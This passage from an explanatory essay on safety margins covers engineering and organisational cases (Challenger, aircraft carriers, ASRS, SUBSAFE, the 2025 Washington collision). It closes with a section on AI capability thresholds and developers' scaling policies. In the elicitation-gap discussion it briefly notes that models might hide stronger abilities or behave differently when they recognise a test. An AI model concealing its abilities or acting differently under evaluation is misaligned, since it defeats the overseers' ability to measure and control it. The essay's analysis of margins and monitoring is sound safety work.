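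The acceptance of O-ring erosion fails on every count. Thiokol and Marshall developed their limits after the damage had appeared, when more launches were waiting. They learned from tests on cut rings how much damage a ring could survive, but not what determined how much damage the next flight would cause. Most of the people who reviewed the argument belonged to the organisations that had to deliver the boosters on time.

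The first question is the hardest to apply, because most organisations are always under some pressure to save money. An auditor can check whether the criteria for a smaller margin were written before the budget cut or missed deadline that the reduction is meant to address. If they were, nobody can have written them to fit it. A reduction that fails this test may still be safe, but the owner of the margin should then ask for stronger evidence on the other two questions.

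Quad Cities shows that a reduction can pass a careful review and still expose an unknown risk. Operators can limit the harm by reducing a margin in small steps and pausing after each one to inspect parts that analysts did not expect to change. They should also decide beforehand what finding would make them restore the old margin, and who has the authority to order it.

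## Organising people so that doubts reach those who decide

People with the authority to restore a safety margin can act only after they hear that something is wrong. That warning often has to come from a junior person who is afraid of looking foolish or causing a delay. Even managers can hold back, as Robert Ebeling did at Thiokol before the Challenger disaster.

A *high-reliability organisation* runs hazardous operations with far fewer accidents than expected given their complexity. In the 1980s, researchers began studying how such organisations do this.

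### What researchers saw on aircraft carriers

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts describe their time aboard two US Navy aircraft carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise. They were also studying air traffic control and a Californian electricity grid, and the research later included commercial nuclear reactors.

Aircraft carriers puzzled the researchers most. Sailors, many of them about 20 years old, launch and land jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and bombs. About half the officers leave each year, and almost the whole crew changes about every 40 months. A carrier's formal hierarchy is steep, but during flight operations people of different ranks work together almost as equals.

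Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has a duty to suspend operations immediately, without asking anyone, if they see a danger. Superiors may review and criticise the decision afterwards, but they don't punish a sailor who was wrong, and they often publicly praise one who was right.

The crew also check each other constantly. A landing jet catches one of four cables across the deck. Each cable has its own braking machine, and a separate team sets each machine for the jet's weight. Up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening when the teams call out the settings. Experienced listeners pay little attention to routine talk but react almost instantly to anything unexpected. By April 1987 the Enterprise had recorded 250,000 landings, which required about a million settings, without losing an aircraft to a wrong setting.

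The Enterprise may have been no better than other carriers, despite that record. Veterans estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in 20 years, and from this Rochlin and colleagues put the rate at about one in a million settings. A ship with that error rate would have a 37% chance of making a million settings without a serious error. The rate for the whole fleet is still impressive.

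### Five principles and how to check for them

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe condensed this research into five principles in their 2001 book *Managing the Unexpected*. The principles are abstract, so the table pairs each with a practice and a check that an outsider could make at a chemical plant.

| Principle | Practice | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Staff report small faults, and somebody investigates them | Pick a recent minor leak and ask what changed because of it |
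| Reluctance to simplify | Investigators keep going after they find somebody's mistake | Read five closed investigations and count how many end with "operator error" |
| Sensitivity to operations | Managers know the plant's condition today | Ask a manager which safeguards are out of service, then ask the control room |
| Commitment to resilience | Staff practise recovering from faults they did not expect | Hold a drill in which a pump "fails" without warning |
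| Deference to expertise | In an emergency the person who knows most decides, whatever their rank | Ask when a junior worker last stopped a job and how that person's manager reacted |

These checks work better than a staff survey because people can agree that safety comes first without ever stopping a job. Soule, a practitioner from naval nuclear propulsion, which the original research left out, asks in *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe* whether the five principles are enough.

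### Chronic unease

Managers who have gone years without an accident may stop looking for trouble. *Chronic unease* is the opposite, a constant wariness about whether risks are under control. myosh's *How chronic unease can contribute to good OHS outcomes* reports the psychologist Laura Fruhen's view that highly reliable organisations respond to a lack of surprises by doubting their risk management. For example, an uneasy plant manager who had received no fault reports for six months would ask whether people had stopped reporting faults.

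In *Chronic unease for safety in managers*, Fruhen, Flin and McLeod (2014) found little evidence on which to base a definition of chronic unease, so they coded the descriptions in nine articles and identified five themes. Two are traits, pessimism and a tendency to worry. The other three are abilities, namely vigilance, flexible thinking and *requisite imagination*, the ability to picture what could go wrong. For *‘Chronic unease’ for safety in senior managers*, Fruhen and Flin (2016) then interviewed 27 senior managers about their experience of these components and its effects on their behaviour.

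Interviews are a reasonable way to find out what the idea means in practice, but they can't show that uneasy managers have fewer accidents. A manager may worry a lot and do nothing. An auditor should therefore look at what managers do, such as visiting the night shift or paying for a test that nobody required.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

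The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began work in April 1976, fills this gap. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots are more likely to admit a mistake to an agency that can't punish them. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an actual or possible safety problem on a paper or online form.
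2. NASA screens the report. It sends reports of accidents or crimes to the authorities with the names included, and keeps the rest confidential.
3. Analysts can contact the reporter for more detail while they still have the identification strip, a part of the form with the reporter's name.
4. NASA stamps the strip and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved.
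5. If a hazard needs attention, NASA alerts an organisation that may be able to correct it.

The receipt can protect a pilot's licence. The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, but it can still learn of a violation from another source, such as radar. It may then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was not deliberate
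- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she should have become aware of it

The drawback of this bargain is that some people who broke a rule escape a penalty. In the system's early years, the FAA argued that the immunity then offered stopped it from enforcing its rules properly. When it tried to narrow that immunity, the aviation community immediately objected. The present conditions are a sensible compromise because they protect someone with a clean record who makes an honest mistake, but not a pilot who breaks rules on purpose.

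NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. It has received over 2.3 million and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA says the reports also contributed to rules such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. NASA accepts that nobody can count the accidents ASRS has prevented.

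The reports can reveal a hazard but not how common it is, because people choose whether to report, and those who fear a penalty have an extra reason to do so. According to the FAA, less than 20% of reports enter the database that researchers can search.

### The warnings before the 2025 Washington collision

Reports are of little use if nobody examines them together. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The helicopter route passed beneath an approach path for airliners, and nothing in the route's design kept helicopters and airliners apart. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concludes that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters but failed to analyse it sufficiently. The FAA also did not act on recommendations from local controllers and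 helicopter operators.

Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds* reports 15,214 close encounters, 85 of them serious. In the serious ones, the aircraft came within 457 metres of each other horizontally and 61 metres vertically, according to FlightGlobal. FAA staff had mostly reviewed such encounters one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule. An encounter in which everyone obeyed the rules would have looked harmless, even though it was evidence that the rules were inadequate. Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* reports testimony that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports that made the facility look bad.

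One controller in the tower that night had a more immediate doubt that he did not voice. He was handling both the helicopters and the airliners near the airport, and later said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision. He would have asked for a colleague to take over the helicopters if two more had arrived. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, explains that enough staff were present to split the job. But the tower's procedures and training documents gave no guidance on how or when a controller should ask for relief. With a written limit on the number of aircraft, a busy controller would not have had to judge his own workload.

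These problems continued after the investigation. The National Academies found hazardous gaps still present in November 2026, according to *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National* (Daleo, 2026).

### Why a good team may report more errors

Managers who discourage reports because they look bad are treating the number of reports as a measure of danger. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reports that, in a study of eight hospital units, those whose members rated their nurse manager and their team more highly had higher rates of detected drug errors. Amy Edmondson had made an assumption similar to the managers' and expected fewer errors in units with better leadership and working relationships.

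Her explanation is that the detected rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse in a punitive unit who said, after making a mistake, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." In the open units, managers discussed their own mistakes with staff. Because units in the same hospital could differ in this way, a hospital-wide average might hide a ward where nobody dares to speak.

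If one unit makes 20 errors a month and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 25%, the records will contain 16 errors from the safer unit and 10 from the more dangerous one. An inspector who rewards low counts will reward the more dangerous unit and give the safer one a reason to report less.

The study covered only eight units, and the better-rated ones might really have made more errors, for instance because they had sicker patients. It therefore does not establish that a high count is a good sign, only that nobody should judge an organisation by its incident count without knowing how willing its staff are to report.

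Many organisations have to interpret counts of safety reports and incidents. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, in its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, treats a fall in reports from its members as encouraging, but says it will check that "Reporting Fatigue" is not the cause. Totals can also hide a change in severity. Ryan (2026), in *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*, notes that American runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway by mistake, fell slightly overall while the most serious kind rose by 44%.

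An inspector can partly avoid this problem by counting serious events separately, since they are harder to hide. Comparing reports with an automatic record is even better. If radar shows 50 close encounters and staff reported five of them, the inspector learns how often aircraft come too close and that staff reported only one in ten cases.

### SUBSAFE

Some organisations give the people who raise doubts the power to stop work. The US Navy does this in SUBSAFE, its programme for keeping submarines watertight and able to return to the surface. The Navy created it in June 1963, less than two months after the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people on board.

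*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gives the Navy's best account of the loss of the submarine Thresher. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, and salt water shorted out electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. Ice then blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up. During Thresher's last shipyard visit, workers had used a new ultrasonic test on 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints and found 14% substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints would have been substandard. But the yard tested joints only as far as it could without delaying the ship.

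Nobody knows exactly why the submarine was lost. Volunteers who studied the declassified records for the U.S. Naval Institute link the loss to its increased operating depth. SUBSAFE does not depend on knowing the cause, because a submarine that can recover from flooding is safer however the flooding starts.

The programme divides responsibility between three independent offices:

- **The technical authority** sets the standards and is the only one that can approve a departure from them.
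- **The programme manager** is responsible for cost and schedule, and has to present the evidence that the submarine is safe.
- **The safety and quality office** audits everybody's work.

Any of the three can halt certification until an issue is resolved, and the official who signs the certificate must first discuss and resolve dissenting opinions. An engineer who doubts a weld therefore doesn't have to persuade the person whose deadline depends on it.

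The Navy carries out two kinds of audit. A *certification audit* covers one submarine after construction or a major overhaul, and checks a sample of its equipment and records. A *functional audit* covers an organisation, such as a shipyard or the Navy's own headquarters, and includes watching people work. Auditors want a signed record of each weld and test, and the Navy will not certify work that lacks one, however well it was done. When workers later open a certified system, they must sign for what they did and show that they restored it.

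Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, the Scorpion, in 1968 with 99 people on board. The Scorpion was not certified under the SUBSAFE programme, and Sullivan believes the programme would not have prevented its loss. According to NAVSEA, the Navy's engineering command, no SUBSAFE-certified submarine has been lost.

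The comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because the earlier period includes the primitive submarines of the 1910s and 1920s. But even if better technology alone had already cut losses to one every ten years, the chance of at most one loss in 40 years would have been only about 9%. The programme very probably helped, although other changes after Thresher may also have contributed.

Reviews in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent, and that they were starting to treat standards as goals instead of requirements. Audits by an independent safety office, which the Navy set up in September 1985, helped reveal the problem. To remind staff of the danger, the Navy makes them attend a yearly session where they listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

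### The independent technical authority at NASA

In the Shuttle programme, the managers who had to launch on time also decided which departures from the standards were acceptable. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority much like the Navy's. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

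In the board's text, as published by Spaceflight Now, only the authority could grant waivers of technical standards. It would also decide what counts as an anomaly, analyse trends and hazards across the whole Shuttle, and verify independently that each flight was ready. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, so a programme manager could not cut its budget.

Its most useful power may be deciding what counts as an anomaly. Shuttle managers had come to treat foam strikes as a repair problem, and people don't request waivers for things they consider normal. An engineer outside the programme could have kept classifying the strikes as anomalies until somebody explained them.

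According to SpaceRef, a group that checked NASA's preparations for returning to flight concluded that the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, and cited the new authority. But such an office can weaken over time. Space and Defense's *NASA’s Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Releases 2025 Annual Report* lists technical authority, budgets and workforce capability among the interconnected pressures that the panel considers NASA's most significant risks.

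### Whether accidents are inevitable

Charles Perrow doubted that any organisation could make certain technologies safe. He set out *normal accident theory* in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of cooling water.

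Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that have both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. In an interactively complex system, small faults can combine in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee. In a tightly coupled system, each event quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack for recovery. He also thought the two features call for opposite kinds of management, because complexity requires local people to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow central orders without delay.

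The carrier studies partly resolve this dilemma. Flight crews follow strict routines and still let a junior sailor halt operations, so an organisation can combine central rules with local authority. But stopping is usually safe on a flight deck. At Three Mile Island, operators had to work out what was happening before they could know which action was safe.

Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near-misses, even though the weapons had never exploded by accident or started a war, a record that seemed to favour the high-reliability school. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, apparently a bear, that was climbing the fence, and set off the sabotage alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off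 the wrong alarm, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off for what they thought was a war, until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Sagan also found that safeguards had created dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, partly so that its crew could report whether the base had been attacked. In 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed a few miles from Thule with four nuclear weapons on board. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have mistaken the loss of contact for a Soviet attack. Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained this history better. He added that military organisations had often failed to learn from near-misses because admitting them would have been embarrassing.

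His opponents could reply that none of these near-misses ended in disaster. The officer on the runway did what a high-reliability organisation would want. But these close calls give little reason to be confident that the next one will end safely.

Both theories are hard to refute. Perrow expected accidents eventually, so no period without accidents proves him wrong. Supporters of the high-reliability school can say after an accident that the organisation had stopped being reliable. In 2001 the American submarine Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese fishing vessel, killing nine people, after crew members had failed to question their captain. The newsletter of an American patient-safety foundation, APSF (2003), says that the submarine went from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours". If an organisation can lose its reliability that fast, its current reliability is little evidence that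 it will be reliable in the future.

The two sides disagree more about which accident rates are acceptable than about the rates themselves. If good organisation cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one in 50 years falls from about 39% to 5%. That is a large improvement, but a 5% chance of accidental nuclear war would still be far too high. For such a risk, Perrow's advice to redesign the technology or give it up is worth considering even if the organisation is excellent.

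#### The charge of picking winners

The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records and described what they had in common. Without a matching group of organisations with bad records, nobody can tell which practices led to the good ones. Ordinary organisations may also cross-check constantly and argue at length over planning, and still have accidents.

Later events support the criticism. Air traffic control was one of the three original examples, and in 1987 Rochlin and colleagues praised controllers for using fixed rules to keep aircraft well apart. After the Washington collision, investigators listed deficiencies in the FAA's safety culture among their concerns. The FAA may have declined in 40 years, or its Washington tower may never have been typical.

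A good record in one part of an organisation is also weak evidence about the rest. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that researchers studied units such as flight decks, which may not represent the whole ship. The Enterprise had a perfect record of cable settings, but it ran aground on Bishop Rock off San Diego. Its navigation bridge worked under more formal rules than its flight deck, and Roberts thought the bridge would have benefited from the flight deck's freedom to call a halt.

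### Whether adopting the principles reduces accidents

The best test of these practices would be to introduce them in some organisations and not in others, then compare accident rates. Hospitals are the most promising place for such a test because they are numerous and harm patients often enough for the rates to be compared. A 2019 evidence review for the US Department of Veterans Affairs found that hospitals which adopted high-reliability programmes tended to report fewer serious safety events afterwards. But the studies it covered could seldom rule out other causes, such as a general improvement in care over the same years.

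Other researchers compare units at a single point in time. Chang and Mark (2011), in *Moderating Effects of Learning Climate on the Impact of RN Staffing*, used data from 279 nursing units in 146 American hospitals to examine how a unit's willingness to learn from errors affects the link between working conditions and medication errors. Such a design can reveal a pattern but can't show that making a unit more willing to learn would change its number of errors. If a study relies on errors that staff report, it also has Edmondson's problem, since a programme that makes people more open may raise the number of reported errors while making patients safer.

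The evidence is therefore encouraging for hospitals but thin elsewhere. Nuclear plants can't wait for a trial to show which practices prevent meltdowns, because meltdowns are too rare. They can still adopt practices that need few resources and make sense whichever theory is right, such as protecting people who report faults. They can also measure something more frequent than accidents, such as how long a reported fault takes to resolve.

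### What it costs

Giving everyone the power to stop work will cause unnecessary stops. If each of 100 workers wrongly halts the job once in 1,000 shifts, about one shift in ten will have a false alarm. Navies accept this on aircraft carriers because a stop delays flight operations by minutes, while a crash can kill many people. A plant that takes two days to restart may need to let any worker pause a step at once but have a shift engineer decide whether to shut down.

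Unease slows decisions too. TÜV Rheinland's *Chronic unease* admits that uneasy people may raise needless concerns, but argues that this is better than a major accident. That is a fair argument for decisions that could kill people, but it doesn't justify delaying an office move or a new logo, so managers should reserve the slower procedure for a short list of hazards. SUBSAFE, for example, covers flooding and recovery and leaves fires, weapons and the reactor to other programmes.

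Managers are tempted to save money by cutting training. When the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks for this reason, the crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise, and Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to people and equipment.

Paperwork can also replace the attention it was meant to support. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that Shuttle managers and engineers deferred to "layered and cumbersome regulations" over the fundamentals of safety. *Organizing for Reliability* retells an old story about an artillery drill in which no one could explain one soldier's task, until a veteran of the First World War recognised that the soldier was there to hold horses the unit no longer had.

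SUBSAFE also requires a lot of paperwork, but auditors will use each record to check a particular weld or valve. A plant manager can check whether a form is useful by asking the people who fill it in who reads it and what that person has done as a result. If nobody can give an example, the manager should find out what the form was for, and then either assign someone to read it or abolish it.

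## Setting margins on AI capability thresholds

A company that develops frontier AI has to decide when a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Several leading developers have published *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they say they will require such safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber attacks. A model meets this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. By the time a test has shown this beyond doubt, the model may already have done harm, so the developer needs to act at a lower level of ability. The gap between that level and the threshold is a safety margin.

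### What stands in for load and capacity

For an AI model, the load is what the model can do, and the capacity is the greatest ability that the present safeguards can handle. Developers can't observe either directly. They estimate the first from test results and treat the threshold as an estimate of the second, so

safety factor = threshold ÷ measured ability

This formula suits a measure of ability called the *time horizon*, which the independent research organisation METR estimates for new models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If a developer believes its safeguards are adequate for models with time horizons of up to 40 hours, and a model's time horizon is 10 hours, the safety factor is 4.

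Most real thresholds are described in words, so a margin can't be calculated from them directly. The developer has to choose a test score to represent the description, and the margin's reliability depends on how well the score does so. Many existing tests are poorly suited to this. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harm.

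### What the margin has to cover

The margin has to cover four sources of error. The most obvious is *measurement error*. A time horizon depends on which tasks the testers chose and on luck in each attempt, and testers have few tasks long enough to challenge the best models.

The second is the *elicitation gap*, the difference between what a model does in a test and what it can do. Testers may write poor prompts, provide too few tools or stop the model too early. They may also not yet know the best way to use the model. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* says that GPT-4 was already good at reasoning in steps, which led the company to develop the technique further and build its later reasoning models. A test of GPT-4 without step-by-step reasoning would have missed much of what the model could do. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report*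 (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might notice tests more often, than the company believes.

The third is growth before the next test, because developers keep training models and finding better ways to use them.

Finally, the safeguards may be weaker than believed, which lowers the capacity instead of raising the load. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content. The company also raised its estimate of one chemical and biological risk, though only to "low". Anyone who calculated a safety factor during those months would have overestimated it.

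### Working out the trigger

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours. Ability doubles every four months, the developer tests every three months, and its tests may find only half of what a model can do. In three months, ability grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or 1.68. The measured level at which the developer should act is therefore

trigger = 40 ÷ (1.68 × 2) = 11.9 hours

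To check this, take a model that scores just under 12 hours. Its real time horizon may be nearly 24 hours, and three months later a model on the same trend would reach 40 hours.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Total factor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.4 | 12 hours |
| Tests every month | 2.4 | 17 hours |
| Safeguards adequate only up to 30 hours | 4.5 | 9 hours |
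| Ability doubles every two months | 5.7 | 7 hours |
| New safeguards take four months to install | 6.7 | 6 hours |

The last row matters when a developer starts building safeguards only after a model passes the trigger. The model may reach the threshold by the next test, so the developer needs extra time. If the safeguards are ready and only need switching on, the higher trigger is enough.

The calculation so far leaves out measurement error, which can be larger than everything else combined. In 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder reported that METR could barely measure the model. If the true figure was 8.5 hours, the model was below the 12-hour trigger and, if the test missed nothing, about nine months from the threshold, but if it was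 55 hours, the model had already passed it.

One solution is to compare the trigger with the top of the interval instead of the central estimate. If the top is always about 3.4 times the central estimate, as with a top of 55 hours and a central estimate of 16, this has the same effect as lowering the trigger from 12 hours to 3.5. If the central estimate doubles every four months, the developer would have to act about seven months earlier.

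Multiplying all the allowances together soon produces an absurdly low threshold, as it can in toxicology. Allowing for both this measurement error and the table's last three assumptions puts the trigger at about 23 minutes, which frontier models passed long ago. Every new model would set it off, so it would no longer help to decide which models need more protection. It is better to reduce the uncertainties, for instance by testing more often, writing longer tasks and paying outsiders to draw out more of the model's capabilities.

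### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) requires signatories to set criteria for acceptable risk and to include a safety margin when they apply those criteria (Measure 4.1 of the safety and security chapter). The Code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

The margin has to allow for uncertainty about the source of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The source of the risk is uncertain partly because a model may improve after the assessment. The assessment may not have drawn out the model's full ability, and people may get round the safeguards or switch them off. These three uncertainties cover all four sources of error in the worked example.

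The Code gives no number, however, and requires only that the margin be appropriate to the risk. American aviation rules require a factor of 1.5 and specify how a manufacturer must demonstrate it. An AI company could argue for 1.2 or for 12, and a regulator would have no standard figure to compare it with. A fixed number would be hard to justify while companies measure ability in such different ways, but the Code could reasonably require them to publish their number and how they calculated it.

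### Treating doubt as a crossing

OpenAI has several times treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. In July 2025 it applied its safeguards for "High" biological and chemical ability to ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it took the same precaution over cyber attacks with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had.

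This practice works like a fail-safe device, because doubt leads to the more protected state. It also reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before the Challenger launch. In the worked example, a developer following this practice would act once the top of the confidence interval passed 40 hours, so it would treat Claude Mythos Preview as over the threshold.

The rule has two weaknesses. A company decides for itself how much evidence it needs to rule a danger out, so a company that accepts weak evidence will rarely have to take precautions. The rule also makes no allowance for growth in capability. Only 25 days passed between OpenAI's statement of doubt about Astra and its confirmation, which would have been too little time to design safeguards from scratch.

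Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, set out early-warning tests with an alert level low enough to flag a model that might reach a threshold before the next round of tests. An alert gives staff time to prepare. The company aimed to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and after every three months of further fine-tuning. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for cyber attacks but, in the company's judgement, not the threshold itself. Outsiders can check the size of the margin only if the company publishes both levels on the same scale.

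### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold buffer in compute between the tests' warning level and the dangerous ability. After allowing for growth between tests, that left a factor of 1.5 for anything else. Such a buffer works only if ability rises predictably with compute, and it gives little protection against a new technique that gets more out of an existing model. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal forecasts of how much test results might improve before the next round.

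Version 3 of the policy, in February 2026, went much further and dropped Anthropic's promise to stop training automatically if adequate safeguards were not ready. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that models had come close to some thresholds, and no one could say whether they had crossed them. In biology, the available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, also argued that stopping while others continued could let companies with weaker protections set the pace of development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one at least as capable.

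Ambiguous tests are a poor reason to give up a firm threshold, because margins exist to deal with that problem. Anthropic had applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The argument about competitors is stronger, because a company that keeps a margin alone bears the whole burden while its rivals can still cause the harm. Version 3 replaces firm limits with regular risk reports, a public roadmap of safety goals and outside review. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls this version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

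The policy's threshold for automated research shows how Anthropic now handles borderline cases. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE.

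METR then examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The threshold of 2 is well inside that interval. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

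On 10 November Anthropic told American investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. It explained that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators". By the time scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished, and Anthropic admitted that it had previously recognised an acceleration only after it happened. Acting on a forecast was therefore a proper use of a margin.

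Outsiders still can't tell how large the margin was. Anthropic withheld forecasts that METR had seen, and the filing omits how much acceleration the company expects and when. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason to keep some details from the public, but withholding them makes independent review more important. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

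The response to crossing a threshold is also less definite than in engineering, where an aircraft part that fails its strength test does not fly. Anthropic's policy includes plans for this stage, such as recording all critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. But when the company announced that it had met the threshold, it said it was still "evaluating the implications".

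### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Common limits would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass a first limit until they can monitor AI behaviour better, for instance with a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. He suggested basing the limit on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, along with other measurements. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported limits of this kind in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki gave no figure or date for the first limit.

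Models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Log-perplexity is the average loss over a long text. GPT-3.5's log-perplexity was 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. GPT-4 scored 0.91. A later model at about 0.76, or 47%, began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics.

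A limit on perplexity is attractive mainly because nobody has to list the dangerous abilities in advance. Pachocki expects more powerful abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. While a threshold for cyber attacks protects only against those attacks, a perplexity limit could also hold back abilities that nobody has thought of, much as a general reserve of strength can protect a structure against an unforeseen load.

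However, perplexity measures only the first stage of training. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025. OpenAI accepts that other tests are needed, and those tests would have to cover everything that happens after the first stage.

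Log-perplexity is also difficult to compare across laboratories, because their models may divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte text equally well, each with a total loss of 200 nats. If one divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Measuring the loss per byte removes this difference, since both models lose about 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this approach.

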